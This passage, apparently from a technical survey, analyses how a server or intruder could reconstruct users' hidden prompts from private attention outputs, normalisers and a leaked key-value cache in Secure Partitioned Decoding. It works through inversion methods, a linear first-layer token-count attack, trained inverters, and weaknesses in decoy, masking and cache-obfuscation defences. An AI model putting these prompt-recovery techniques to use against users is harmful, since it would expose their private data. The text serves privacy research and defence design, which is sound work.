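The normaliser is not a count of tokens. The prompt $\{0,0,0,0\}$ also has a normaliser of 4, but its average is 0, so an attacker who knows both the normaliser and the average could tell it apart from $P$.

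The normaliser also removes a second ambiguity in the averages, which arises if a guess can change the keys without changing the values. If the attacker adds 1 to both keys in $P$ and leaves the values at 0 and 1, the exponentials become 3 and 9 and the average is still 0.75. But the normaliser rises from 4 to 12, and $Y$ rises from 0.60 to about 0.69.

Real models can allow such guesses if the attacker accepts any vectors as embeddings. In Llama 3 8B, an embedding has 4,096 entries, but a token's values in one layer have only 1,024. The embedding can therefore change in at least 3,072 independent ways without changing the values, and many of these would change the keys. Llama 2 7B does not compress its values, so changing an embedding almost always changes them. An attacker who considers only real tokens can usually ignore this ambiguity, since two real embeddings are very unlikely to differ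 without changing the values.

### When the full output is less useful

An attacker cannot recover the normaliser from $Y$ if $A_{pub}$ equals $A_{pvt}$, because mixing two identical averages gives the same result in any proportion. In the example, the two would be equal if the answer so far were $\{0,1\}$, the same tokens as in $P$. Near matches are most likely when the answer copies much of the prompt, but then the server can already read much of the prompt in the answer.

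Recovery is also unreliable when the prompt has far more weight than the answer. Suppose every token has an exponential of 1, and a prompt of 999 tokens precedes a single generated token. The true $w$ is 0.999. If rounding changes this to 0.9995, the estimated normaliser roughly doubles, from 999 to 1,999. If the prompt and the answer had equal weight, the same error of 0.0005 would change the estimate by only about 0.2%. The public cache is a poor reference at the start of an answer to a long prompt, and improves as the answer grows.

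When the answer has most of the weight, a change in $A_{pvt}$ changes $Y$ by only $w$ times as much. In a head that gives the prompt 1% of its attention, replacing one prompt token with another affects $Y$ a hundred times less than it affects $A_{pvt}$, and rounding can easily hide the change in $Y$. For such heads, an attacker would do better to fit $A_{pvt}$ directly.

$Y$ alone is not always enough either, even in exact arithmetic. With one generated token, 0, a third prompt, $S = \{0,0,0,1,1\}$, gives the same $Y$ as $P$, although their private averages differ. A second generated token, 1, removes this ambiguity. The query is $\ln 3$ in both steps of the table.

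| Prompt | $A_{pvt}$ | $\gamma_{pvt}$ | $Y$ after generated token 0 | $Y$ after generated tokens 0 and 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $P = \{0,1\}$ | 0.750 | 4 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| $R = \{0,0,1,1\}$ | 0.750 | 8 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| $S = \{0,0,0,1,1\}$ | 0.667 | 9 | 0.600 | 0.692 |

An attacker who fits only $A_{pvt}$ cannot distinguish $P$ from $R$. One who fits only $Y$ cannot distinguish $P$ from $S$ after one generated token, but can distinguish all three prompts after two. An attacker with both $A_{pvt}$ and $\gamma_{pvt}$ can distinguish all three prompts after a single query.

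### The server already has the normaliser

By the merging theorem, $Y$ depends only on $A_{pvt}$, $\gamma_{pvt}$ and the public cache, all of which the server has before merging. Any guessed prompt that reproduces $A_{pvt}$ and $\gamma_{pvt}$ for a query will also reproduce $Y$, so checking $Y$ can't eliminate any more guesses.

The equation for $Y$ therefore improves only on an attack that has access to the normaliser but does not use it, as with Gim and colleagues' equation for $A_{pvt}$. The strongest test a server can run is to fit $A_{pvt}$ and $\gamma_{pvt}$ together, which avoids the rounding problems above and does not need the public cache.

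The private process could withhold $\gamma_{pvt}$ by doing the merge itself and returning only $Y$, but the server would first have to send it $A_{pub}$ and $\gamma_{pub}$. In the example, the server would then need one more token to identify the prompt, since the two values of $Y$ in the table are enough to tell the three prompts apart.

Other protocols that split an exact attention calculation between machines need the same kind of information. In Cascade, by Thomas and colleagues, the machine that calculates attention between two groups of tokens stores the largest score for each query and the sum of the exponentials, which the protocol needs to merge the results. That machine also receives the keys and values, so the sum gives it no extra information about the tokens in its group.

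In Secure Partitioned Decoding, the private process would reveal more about the prompt if it returned the largest score as a separate number, because this score is the dot product of the query with a single key, not an average over keys. In the example, $P$ has a largest score of $\ln 3$, and dividing this by the query gives the largest $x$ in the prompt, which is 1. The reported traffic is too small to include a separate score, so the private process presumably incorporates it into the normaliser.

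### What further generated tokens contribute

Each generated token adds a key and a value to the public cache and produces new queries for the private process. Only the new queries can give the server more information about the prompt.

In the table above, $Y$ for $P$ rises from 0.600 to 0.750 when the second token arrives, but the query is the same in both steps, so the private process returns the same average and normaliser. The server could have calculated the second value of $Y$ from the first reply and the new token.

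A new query can rule out guesses that match everything observed so far. If embeddings can be any numbers, the prompt $\{-1.01, -1.01, 1.10\}$ is hard to tell apart from $P$ using the query $\ln 3$. Both have an average of about 0.75 and a normaliser of about 4, so their values of $Y$ are almost the same whatever the public cache contains. For the query $\ln 9$, $P$ gives an average of 0.90 and a normaliser of 10, while the other prompt gives about 1.06 and 11.4.

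These new equations are just as useful to an attacker who never looks at the public cache. A longer answer makes the server more likely to have enough different queries to determine the prompt, even if it deletes each key and value after use and keeps only the queries and replies.

### Traces of the prompt in the public cache

An attacker who doesn't have the replies learns much more from the public cache than one who does. The server keeps the cache in ordinary memory, so an intruder who copied that memory at one moment might get the cache without the record of past queries and replies.

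An attacker with the model's weights can recover the generated tokens from the cache's first-layer entries. The entries depend on the hidden prompt only from the second layer onward, because a transformer adds each layer's attention output to the layer's input and computes the next layer's keys and values from the result.

One more step in the example shows this. If we ignore the rest of the layer's processing and suppose the second layer also uses its input as both key and value, the generated token 0 enters the second layer as $0 + Y$. Its cache entry is 0.60 if the prompt was $P$ and about 0.667 if it was $R$, so an intruder who sees the cache but no private attention outputs can tell these prompts apart. Like someone who knows only $Y$, the intruder still can't tell $P$ from $S$ until the second generated token is in the cache.

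Real layers also rescale the vectors and pass them through a small neural network, so an intruder may not be able to subtract the token's embedding to get $Y$. But an intruder with the weights can still test a guessed prompt by running it and the answer through the model and comparing the resulting cache entries with the stolen ones.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that these traces almost always identify the prompt in principle. It covers the last token's final hidden state, whereas the last layer's cache entry is computed from that token's state one layer earlier. A model cut off at that earlier layer is still a transformer, so the same proof should apply to it. Multiplying by the key and value matrices could give two different states the same cache entry, but with finitely many possible prompts this would be unlikely. In exact arithmetic, even a single generated token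 should therefore have different entries in the deeper layers for different prompts.

Nikolaou and colleagues found that the states of different prompts were further apart in deeper layers. If this also holds after a long answer, the deeper layers of a stolen cache would be the most useful for telling similar prompts apart.

Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked key-value cache as a natural setting for their token-by-token recovery algorithm, but the algorithm could not start on the public cache. The earliest public entry belongs to a token after the whole prompt, so the intruder would have to guess every prompt token before making the first comparison.

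The same difficulty limits Luo and colleagues' inversion and collision attacks. Applied to the public cache, the inversion attack would recover the answer's tokens from the first layer, but not the prompt's tokens. The collision attack could not begin in the deeper layers without a guess at the whole prompt.

Luo and colleagues' injection attack doesn't need to recover tokens one by one. An intruder could load the public cache into a copy of the model and add the instruction to repeat the earlier content. The model would probably repeat the answer, since only the answer has its own keys and values in the cache. It might also include details from the prompt that the answer did not mention, but Luo and colleagues did not test this. Their attack worked best on LLaMA 7B, which they take as evidence that models with uncompressed keys and values preserve more of the context. If so, the public cache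 of such a model may also contain clearer traces of the prompt.

Obfuscating the public cache would not necessarily keep an intruder from reading the answer. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on KV-Cloak, a scheme that Luo and colleagues designed to protect caches in ordinary memory. The attack uses a single calibration input of one repeated token to learn how to undo the scheme's mixing. In tests on eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered every token and the number of times it occurred, though not necessarily the order. The reconstructed text scored 0.947 for similarity in meaning to the original, and the attack's first guess at a sensitive value was correct 97.5% of the time. Because the attack recovers tokens from their own cache entries, using it on the public cache would presumably reveal the answer but not the prompt.

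The traces give the server no new information, because it calculated every public key and value from the weights, the generated tokens and the replies it had already received. This is an instance of the *data-processing inequality* from information theory, which states that no calculation on data can increase the information it contains about its source. A server that deleted its records of the replies but kept the public cache would be in the same position as the intruder, except that it would already have the hidden prompt.

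### Compared with reading only the response

The server can distinguish $P$ from $R$ using one reply, but someone who reads only the response has much less information. Suppose the model in the example chooses 1 as its next token with probability $Y$, and otherwise 0. The probability is 60% after $P$ and about 67% after $R$, but the reader sees only one choice, which could easily have followed either prompt. To tell the prompts apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the reader would need more than 500 independent choices made under the same conditions.

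This is central to why Gim and colleagues prefer fitting $Y$ to guessing from the response. Nazir and colleagues found that published attacks also do better when they have the model's probabilities as well as the text. But the server calculates these probabilities from the generated tokens and the private replies. Going from the replies to the probabilities, and then to the text, can lose information about the prompt but cannot add any.

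The table compares four attackers in the example where the true prompt is $P$. Each attacker knows that the prompt is $P$, $R$ or $S$, and the model has processed one generated token.

| Attacker | What the attacker has | What a guess must reproduce | Prompts still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of the response | generated text | a response the model could plausibly give | $P$, $R$, $S$ |
| Intruder with the public cache | weights, generated text, keys and values of generated tokens | the cache entries in deeper layers | $P$, $S$ |
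| Attacker who ignores the normaliser | weights, queries, $A_{pvt}$ | the private averages | $P$, $R$ |
| Server using its full records | weights, generated text, queries, $A_{pvt}$, $\gamma_{pvt}$, public cache | the private averages and normalisers | $P$ |

With Llama 3 8B, each generated token gives a reader of the response at most about 17 bits. The token's keys and values across all 32 layers take up about a million bits at 16 bits per number, about half as much as its private attention outputs. These sizes do not show how much of the prompt an attacker could recover, but they mean that failing to infer the prompt from the response is poor evidence about what the server, or an intruder with the public cache, could recover.

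## Can an attacker with limited computation find the solution?

Even if only one prompt fits the server's records, the attacker can't find it by trying every prompt. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about $10^{511}$ prompts of 100 tokens. If a language model could narrow each token down to ten plausible choices, $10^{100}$ prompts would still remain. A practical attack has to use the errors of wrong guesses to find better ones.

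Each step of such a search takes little computation. For a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer in Llama 2 7B, predicting the first-layer replies and working out how to adjust the guess takes very roughly 15 billion arithmetic operations. A modern graphics processor could run 50,000 such steps, the limit Dong and colleagues set in their attack on hidden states, within minutes, but making the steps lead to the right prompt is harder.

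### Why gradient descent can fail

Gradient descent is reliable when the error is *convex*, meaning that the error at the midpoint of any two guesses is at most the average of their errors. The attack's error is not convex. Suppose again that keys and values equal the embeddings, that the model ignores positions, and that the secret prompt consists of $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,1)$. The query $(1.1, 0)$ gives the reply $(0.75, 0.25)$. The guesses $a\,b$ and $b\,a$ both have zero error. Their midpoint has two rows of $(0.5, 0.5)$, which give the reply $(0.5, 0.5)$ and an error of about 0.35.

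Any of the many correct orderings reveals the words, but the search can stall between them. If two guessed rows are identical, they affect every reply in the same way, so each step changes them equally and they never separate. An attacker who started from a matrix of zeros would have this problem with every row. Random starting values and rotary position embeddings both avoid it. With rotary embeddings, however, only one ordering is correct, and some of the wrong ones may fit almost as well.

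Gradient descent also gets little guidance about tokens with low attention weights. If $a_i$ is the weight on guessed token $i$ and $y$ is the predicted reply, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial v_i} = a_i I, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial k_i} = a_i\,(v_i - y)\,q^{T}.$$

Both derivatives are proportional to the weight $a_i$. A guessed row with a ten-thousandth of the weight barely changes the reply, so the search barely moves it. The weight depends on the guess, so a bad starting value can leave a row stuck near that value even if the true token has a large effect on the replies.

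Getting close to the right embedding may not be enough either. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used gradient descent to recover ten-token web texts from GPT-2, a small, older model. The attack had the final hidden state of every prompt token. It recovered one embedding at a time, then tested nearby vocabulary entries against that token's hidden state. With up to 2,000 candidates per token, exact recovery rose from about 14% after 250 gradient descent steps to 84% after 2,000. The standard setting, with 1,000 steps, recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts. With 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates, the attack recovered 97.5% of a set of 200 prompts, taking 27.5 seconds per token. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together.

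The wider search worked because it could check each token separately. The server can only check a whole prompt, and ten candidates for each of 100 tokens give $10^{100}$ combinations. It could instead change one token at a time and keep the changes that reduce the error. Trying every Llama 3 token at every position would take about 12.8 million trials per pass, which is feasible in the first layer. But the right replacement may not reduce the error while many other tokens are wrong.

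### A convergence proof and its limits

A theoretical paper from 2023 poses nearly the same problem as the attack on Secure Partitioned Decoding. Deng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Transformers*, ask whether someone who knows the weights and outputs of an attention layer can recover its input. With one column of $X$ per token, they minimise

$$L(X) = \left\| D(X)^{-1}\exp(X^{T}WX)\,X^{T}V - B \right\|_F^2 + \gamma\,\|X\|_F^2.$$

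$W$ combines the query and key weights, $V$ holds the value weights, $B$ contains the observed outputs, with one row per input token, and $D(X)$ holds the normalisers. The first term measures how badly a guess reproduces the outputs. The second term is a *regulariser*, which penalises large entries in $X$. Its strength $\gamma$ is unrelated to the normalisers $\gamma_{pvt}$ and $\gamma_{pub}$.

Let $X^*$ be the matrix that minimises $L$. Deng and colleagues prove that a version of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, gets within a distance $\epsilon$ of $X^*$ with high probability. The number of steps grows only with $\log(\|X_0 - X^*\|_F/\epsilon)$, where $X_0$ is the starting guess, and the time per step is polynomial in $n$ and $d$. The theorem has three main conditions:

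- $W$, $V$ and $X$ have a size of at most $R$, for some $R > 1$, and so does each entry of $B$.
- The regulariser is strong, with $\gamma$ at least on the order of $ndR^8$.
- $X_0$ is already close to $X^*$. The permitted distance is inversely proportional to a quantity that grows like $n^3d^3R^{10}$.

Deng and colleagues need the strong regulariser because the error may not be convex without it. They call the loss convex in a general description of inversion attacks, but for attention they prove only that its curvature is no lower than about $-72ndR^8$. A large enough $\gamma$ cancels any negative curvature, but it also moves the minimum.

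A comparison with $X = 0$ shows how far. An input of zeros produces outputs of zeros, so $L(0) = \|B\|_F^2$, which is at most $ndR^2$. $L(X^*)$ can't be larger, so $\gamma\|X^*\|_F^2 \le ndR^2$. With $\gamma = 72ndR^8$, this gives

$$\|X^*\|_F \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{72}\,R^3} \approx \frac{0.12}{R^3}.$$

If $R$ is 10, $X^*$ is at most about 0.00012 in size, while the true input may be as large as 10. The theorem therefore guarantees fast convergence to a matrix close to zero, which is usually not the prompt. Deng and colleagues do not derive this bound, and they report no experiments testing their method with a weaker regulariser.

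Their attacker also has different information from the server. The attacker sees an output for every input token but doesn't know the queries, which come from the hidden input. The server has its queries, receives normalisers, and can combine information from many heads and layers, whereas the theorem covers a single head. But the server never receives an output computed at one of the prompt's own tokens.

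More recent theory has made progress on the reverse problem, where the inputs are known and the weights are secret. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover these weights from a model's outputs, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends this to several heads. One of its methods submits an input $X$ and then $-X$. Negating every token leaves the attention scores unchanged, so combining the two outputs cancels the nonlinear step after attention and leaves a simpler function to learn. An honest-but-curious server can't arrange such pairs of queries.

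### Why the attacker can't simply go token by token

Each private reply depends on the whole prompt, so the server can't start with the first token, as the attacks on hidden states do. The same obstacle arises in *gradient inversion*, where an attacker tries to recover text from the weight updates that participants exchange while training a model together. *DAGER* (2024) first finds which tokens occur, then reconstructs their order. For models that generate text, it does this one token at a time, exactly and in polynomial time. In encoders such as BERT, every token attends to all the others, so the attack needs shortcuts to keep an exhaustive search manageable.

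*TIGER* (2026) handles encoders by adjusting the whole embedding matrix at once, which is closer to what the server would have to do. When a batch contained several texts, the original error measure could lead to repeated tokens or even repeated sequences, so the attack adds a second measure that penalises guesses that leave part of the observed gradients unexplained.

*DAGER* can still recover a single text from BERT perfectly when the gradients leave only one candidate token at each position. So mixing is a much smaller obstacle if the attacker can narrow down the tokens in some other way.

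### An easier problem in the first layer

The server may be able to narrow them down by asking how often each vocabulary token occurs, instead of searching for arbitrary vectors. Let $c_t$ be the number of times token $t$ appears in the prompt. The server can compute the token's first-layer key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ from the weights. If the model ignores positions, then

$$\gamma_{pvt} = \sum_t c_t\,e^{q\cdot k_t}, \qquad \gamma_{pvt}A_{pvt} = \sum_t c_t\,e^{q\cdot k_t}\,v_t.$$

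The counts $c_t$ are the only unknowns, and the equations are linear in them. Fitting linear equations by least squares is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get trapped in a wrong local solution. This reformulation follows from the attention formula, but none of the studies discussed here tests it.

In the small example, let the vocabulary be $a$, $b$ and $c = (1,1)$. Their exponentials for the query $(1.1, 0)$ are about 3, 1 and 3. The server receives $(0.75, 0.25)$ and a normaliser of 4, which multiply to $(3, 1)$. The equations are

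$$3c_a + c_b + 3c_c = 4, \qquad 3c_a + 3c_c = 3, \qquad c_b + 3c_c = 1.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $c_b = 1$. The third then gives $c_c = 0$, and the second gives $c_a = 1$. The attacker therefore recovers both tokens from one reply without guessing.

Llama 2 7B has 32,000 vocabulary entries, and its 32 first-layer heads provide 4,128 equations for each generated token. Eight different generated tokens would provide 33,024 equations, enough to determine all the counts if they were independent. Since nearly all the counts are zero, methods designed for *sparse* problems might need fewer equations.

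With rotary position embeddings, the attacker needs a separate unknown for each vocabulary entry at each position, or 3.2 million for a 100-token prompt. The equations remain linear, and their solution would also give the word order. But neighbouring positions have similar effects on the replies, and related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" probably have similar keys and values, so rounding could make them hard to tell apart. This is harder still for longer prompts because each token contributes less to the average.

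The method doesn't work directly in deeper layers, where keys and values depend on the context and the server has no fixed table of them, but it doesn't need those layers if it can solve the first one. Ordinary computers can easily solve a linear problem of this size, so success in the first layer depends mainly on rounding and on how varied the queries are.

### What trained attacks recover from mixed vectors

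An attacking server can also train a model, called an *inverter*, to guess the prompt. The server can make the training data by running public texts through the language model. After training, each new guess takes little computation.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recovered prompts from the probabilities a model gives to the next token. They first replaced one word in each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. The swap left small differences in the probabilities at 16-bit precision, even many tokens later, largely among unlikely tokens. So the probabilities can preserve details of the prompt that have almost no effect on the next word.

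Their inverter divides the 32,000 probabilities into 42 pieces and converts each piece to a vector. It feeds these to T5-base, a text-to-text model with 222 million parameters, which writes out the prompt. The researchers trained it on about 2.3 million instructions of up to 64 tokens each. From a single set of probabilities, it exactly recovered 27% of held-out prompts to Llama 2 7B. The table gives their results for the chat version, with F1 and similarity out of 100.

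| Method | Exact recovery | Token F1 | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inverter using next-token probabilities | 23.4% | 75.8 | 93.6 |
| Inverter using generated text | 0.0% | 65.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4, given examples and the likeliest next tokens | 0.0% | 25.4 | 79.3 |

Similarity can therefore be high even when no prompts are recovered exactly. The inverter also did worse on prompts from other sources, exactly recovering 8.2% of programming requests and 6.6% of conversational ones.

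Nazir and colleagues did better by using many generation steps instead of one. With an inverter trained on 16 steps and tested on 32, they exactly recovered 45% of familiar instructions to Llama 2 Chat and 33% of those to Llama 3 Instruct. Their inverters transferred poorly between models. One trained on Llama 2 7B Chat scored only 38 out of 100 on token F1 when they applied it to Mistral 7B Instruct. Poor transfer would matter little for the server, which can train an inverter for the exact model it runs. Storage is a larger obstacle, as 16-step records for two million prompts took up more than 500 gigabytes.

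Even an estimate of a single hidden state can reveal a prompt's meaning. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe near a Raspberry Pi 5 while it ran Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and used its electromagnetic emissions to estimate the 2,048 numbers in the final hidden state. A small network converted the estimate into 48 vectors, and T5-base, which they had trained on about 2.55 million prompts and their hidden states, reconstructed the prompt from those vectors. Over 1,024 tests, the recovered prompts had an average similarity of 0.82 out of 1 to the originals, and 88.7% contained the right keyword.

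The test was easier than these figures suggest. Every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and a keyword, and the attack used the hidden state just before the model produced that keyword. The server in Secure Partitioned Decoding would see the keyword in the answer anyway. In the examples Alhalawani and colleagues give, the attack recovers a paraphrase of the instruction, such as a request to echo "hello pregnancy" verbatim.

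They also found that hidden states for the same keyword under different instructions had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for different keywords under the same instruction. The next word apparently affected the hidden state more than the rest of the prompt did, which fits Gim and colleagues' argument that attention mainly keeps the information used to predict the next token.

Very short prompts may not require a trained inverter. *GPT, But Backwards* represents each unknown token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and adjusts the weights with a form of gradient descent, periodically resetting the optimiser to escape wrong solutions. This method exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next-best method. Random inputs have no grammar that could help fill gaps, so gradient-based search can evidently separate at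 least a few mixed tokens.

The server could use a trained inverter like the one Nazir and colleagues built, instead of solving attention equations. An attacker with limited computation can therefore probably recover many short, ordinary prompts exactly. The evidence is much weaker for long documents and for details such as account numbers, which an inverter can't guess from context.

### What a direct test would measure

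No one appears to have published an experimental attack on the private replies themselves, in Secure Partitioned Decoding or any other system that splits attention this way.

A fair test would record the queries, attention outputs and normalisers from honest runs, at the precision the system uses. The prompts should range from ten tokens to several thousand and include invented names and numbers that a language model couldn't predict. The answers should include translations, which depend on the whole prompt, and replies to narrow questions, which may depend on only a small part of it.

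The researchers should try both the linear method in the first layer and gradient descent across all layers. Gradient descent should start from random values, because starting near the true prompt would reveal part of the answer. They should also train a model on the replies. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes a possible design for a related problem, in which a secret matrix mixes the rows of a prompt's hidden states. The design is a transformer with about 60 million parameters that takes a set of mixed rows, ignores their order and predicts the original states. For Secure Partitioned Decoding, the transformer would also need the query behind each reply as input.

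The test would need two comparison attackers to measure what the private replies add, one that sees only the answer and one that sees only the final hidden states. It should report exact recovery and similarity in meaning separately, along with the share of invented details recovered and the computing time.

When an attack fails, the researchers can compare its best guess with the true prompt. If the true prompt fits the replies better, the search failed and a better one might succeed. If a wrong prompt fits equally well, the replies don't determine the prompt at that precision. A real attacker can't make this comparison, but may still be able to tell from the size of the remaining error whether the attack worked. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, the total error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for prompts with at least one wrong token than for exact recoveries. The gap would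 probably be much smaller for the server, because its replies average over many tokens and the private process may round them to 16 bits.

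## Do decoys, masks and noise still protect the prompt?

If a server could reconstruct a prompt from the attention outputs, Secure Partitioned Decoding alone would not protect the user. In the third and fourth versions of their paper, Gim and colleagues guarded against this with *Prompt Obfuscation*, which creates decoy prompts. Petridish no longer uses it. Other systems mask or divide the data that the server handles, so that an attacker gets less information.

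### How Prompt Obfuscation makes decoys

Prompt Obfuscation adapts an older technique called *chaffing and winnowing*. To hide the message "Meet at 5 pm", a sender transmits twelve versions, one for each hour. Each version carries a code, and only someone with the right key can tell which code is valid. For a prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. A tool in the private process tags the sensitive segments, such as names, dates and medical conditions. The prototype uses Google's detector for personal information.
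2. A language model reads the text around each tagged segment and proposes replacements that are about as probable as the original.
3. The private process inserts the replacements into copies of the prompt to make $\lambda$ decoys. A secret key determines the real prompt's position among the $\lambda + 1$ variants.
4. The private process computes a private cache for every variant, and the server decodes them all in parallel.
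5. The user receives $\lambda + 1$ answers and uses the same key to pick out the real one.

The model builds each replacement one token at a time. In the third version, the algorithm divides the range of probabilities from 0 to 1 into bins of width $\epsilon/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the segment. At each step, it accepts as candidates the other tokens whose probabilities fall in the same bin as the real token's, keeping at most 512 to limit the work. Each token's probability differs from the original's by at most $\epsilon/n$, so the probabilities of the whole segments differ by at most $\epsilon$. If the algorithm finds too few replacements, the private process can stop and warn the user.

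Decoys also partly protect the answer, which Secure Partitioned Decoding otherwise leaves readable. If the answer repeats a patient's age, the server sees a different age in each variant's answer. This protection is useful even if nobody can reverse the attention outputs.

### How well an attacker can guess

The third version considers an attacker who has reconstructed every variant and knows how probable each one is. Gim and colleagues put the chance of picking the real prompt at

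$$\epsilon + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}.$$

The second term is the chance of a random guess, and $\epsilon$ is the most that knowing the probabilities is supposed to add to that chance. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the algorithm found about 320 replacements for dates in clinical texts and 52 for ages in résumés. The formula gives $0.1 + 1/53$, or about 0.12, for an age and about 0.10 for a date. Adding more decoys would hardly help, because the result can't fall below $\epsilon$.

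This bound is wrong for some sets of decoys. Suppose the real age is a single token with a probability of 0.09, and each of the 52 decoys has a probability of 0.001. All of them fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1, although the real age is ninety times as likely as any decoy. The algorithm would have produced the same set whichever age was real, so the attacker can apply Bayes' rule directly:

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 52 \times 0.001} \approx 0.63.$$

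An attacker who picks the most likely age from this set is right 63% of the time, about five times the claimed limit. The numbers are invented, but such differences in probability are always possible in a large set of decoys. Probabilities add up to at most one, so at most nine tokens can each have a probability above 0.1. With bins of width 0.1, a set of 53 single-token ages must therefore come from the lowest bin, where a decoy's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

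The fourth version fixes this by limiting the ratio between probabilities instead of the difference. Its bins have equal widths on a logarithmic scale, so that

$$\left|\ln P(\text{decoy}) - \ln P(\text{real})\right| \le \epsilon$$

according to the language model that generates the decoys. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each decoy's probability must be within about 10% of the real segment's. A decoy at 0.001 can no longer stand in for a real age at 0.09.

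Let $\eta$ be the number of variants the attacker has recovered, including the real one, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's log-probabilities. The chance that the attacker picks the real prompt is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1+(\eta-1)\,e^{-(\epsilon+2\delta)}}.$$

For 53 variants and a perfectly accurate model, this is about 2.1%, compared with 1.9% for a random guess. The improvement over 12% is partly hypothetical, because the 52 decoys come from the third version's wider bins, and the ratio rule would probably accept fewer.

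The result also depends heavily on $\delta$. If the model's probabilities can be wrong by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, the limit rises from 2.1% to 13.6%. Gim and colleagues did not measure this error, and their tests assume the model represents real prompts accurately.

Judging the protection by the number of decoys is therefore risky. For place names, Llama 2 13B produced 2.4 times as many decoys as Llama 3. Gim and colleagues explain that Llama 3's next-token predictions are more confident, so fewer alternatives have similar probabilities. They also obtained more decoys by raising the *sampling temperature*, which makes a model's probabilities more even. In both cases, the extra decoys may be plausible only under a poorly calibrated model, and an attacker with a better model could rule them out.

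Most of the test prompts contained many sensitive segments, averaging 13 in the clinical texts and 18 in the résumés. The third version handles the segments separately and adds up their values of $\epsilon$. At 0.1 each, 13 segments give a total of 1.3, which doesn't limit a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. If the log-probability differences also add up under the ratio rule, the limit for 53 variants rises to about 6.6%.

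Even that calculation assumes that the segments are independent. Suppose a prompt concerns a 68-year-old with diabetes. An age of 22 and a diagnosis of dementia are each plausible replacements, but a decoy about a 22-year-old with dementia stands out. The private process could avoid such combinations by choosing replacements jointly, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, so Gim and colleagues treat the segments separately.

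### What the decoys give away

Decoys change only the tagged segments. In an example record from the clinical dataset, the tags cover the patient's age, gender, clinic and main complaint, but not that he took Adderall from a friend and used marijuana. An attacker would find both facts in every variant, without needing to guess which variant is real. The untagged text also gives away some tagged details. It refers to "his chest", which reveals the patient's gender, and it describes the heart symptoms again.

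The replacements can resemble one another. For the name "Mrs. Loraine Wicks", the paper lists the first 30 results, including the original. In 29 of them the first name is Loraine, Lillian or Lydia, and the remaining one is "Mrs. Wilson". An attacker with this list would learn the title and probably the first initial, but not which name is real.

The bound also doesn't cover an attacker with outside knowledge. The provider may know a customer's name from the account, or that a clinic treats only children, and could discard most of the decoys immediately. It could also compare prompts sent at different times. If a doctor asks several questions about the same patient, the real age appears in every set, while many of the decoys change with the surrounding text. Each new question can only shorten the list of ages common to all the sets.

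One way of saving memory may let an attacker identify the real prompt without any such knowledge. In the third version, all the decoys use a single set of keys and values for the text they share, while the real prompt has its own. This makes the decoys' caches slightly inaccurate, because in deeper layers the keys and values of words after the replaced segment depend on that segment. The errors do not affect the service because the user discards the decoys' answers.

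But an attacker who has reconstructed all the variants could run each one through the model and compare the predicted replies with the recorded ones. The real prompt's replies should match apart from rounding. If the errors in the decoys' caches are larger than the rounding error, the decoys' replies will not match, and the attacker can identify the real prompt. Nobody appears to have tested this.

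Computing a full cache for every decoy would prevent the comparison, but it would take far more memory. For a 1,000-token prompt to Llama 2 7B with one eight-token sensitive segment and 52 decoys, the decoys need about 0.7 gigabytes with a shared cache and about 27 gigabytes with separate caches.

Decoys also slow down generation, since the server has to decode every variant. For one user, 64 decoys added about 7% to the time per token and 128 added about 30%. With eight users, 16 decoys each added about 25%. Giving every user 52 decoys would therefore slow a busy service substantially, and using the 320 available for dates would slow it even more. Many of the speed tests used only eight decoys, which gives a random guess a one-in-nine chance of being right. Creating the decoys also takes time, about a second for an eight-token segment with up to 512 candidates.

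### Changing what the server sees

Decoys are meant to make a successful reconstruction less useful while leaving each reply intact. The defences in the table below change or withhold the data. No published test of these defences involves fitting a prompt to attention outputs, as an attack on Secure Partitioned Decoding would.

| Defence | What the untrusted side receives | Main cost | Attacks tested | Result |
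|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talaria | masked inputs to matrix multiplications | stored correction tables, constant traffic with the server | trained classifier, gradient search, trained text generator | classifier's token recovery fell from 97.56% to 1.34% |
| *SpliTEE* | inputs with removable noise | attention and other steps on slower protected hardware | trained reconstruction model | about 80% recovery without noise, roughly the level of an unrelated prompt with it |
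| Cascade | some of the tokens' hidden states at each computer | several operators that must not collude | token matching, trained attacks | matching could take about $10^{27}$ model runs for a five-token gap |
| KV-Cloak | stored keys and values under a secret mixing | mixing and unmixing the cache | inversion, collision and injection; later a calibration attack | the calibration attack recovered every token |

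### Talaria's masks

Talaria keeps attention inside the private process and uses the server only to multiply by the model's weights. If $E$ is the matrix of hidden states and $W$ a weight matrix, the private process adds a secret random matrix $M$ and sends $E + M$. The server returns

$$(E+M)W = EW + MW,$$

and the private process subtracts $MW$ to get the result it wanted. With single numbers, if the secret value is 5, the weight is 3 and the mask is 100, the server receives 105 and returns 315. The private process subtracts 300 and is left with 15.

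The private process has to calculate $MW$ without knowing $W$. During setup, it therefore sends the server a matrix $M_{pub}$ and gets back $R_{pub} = M_{pub}W$. For each generation step, it draws a new secret matrix $M_{pvt}$ and uses

$$M = M_{pvt}M_{pub}, \qquad MW = M_{pvt}R_{pub}.$$

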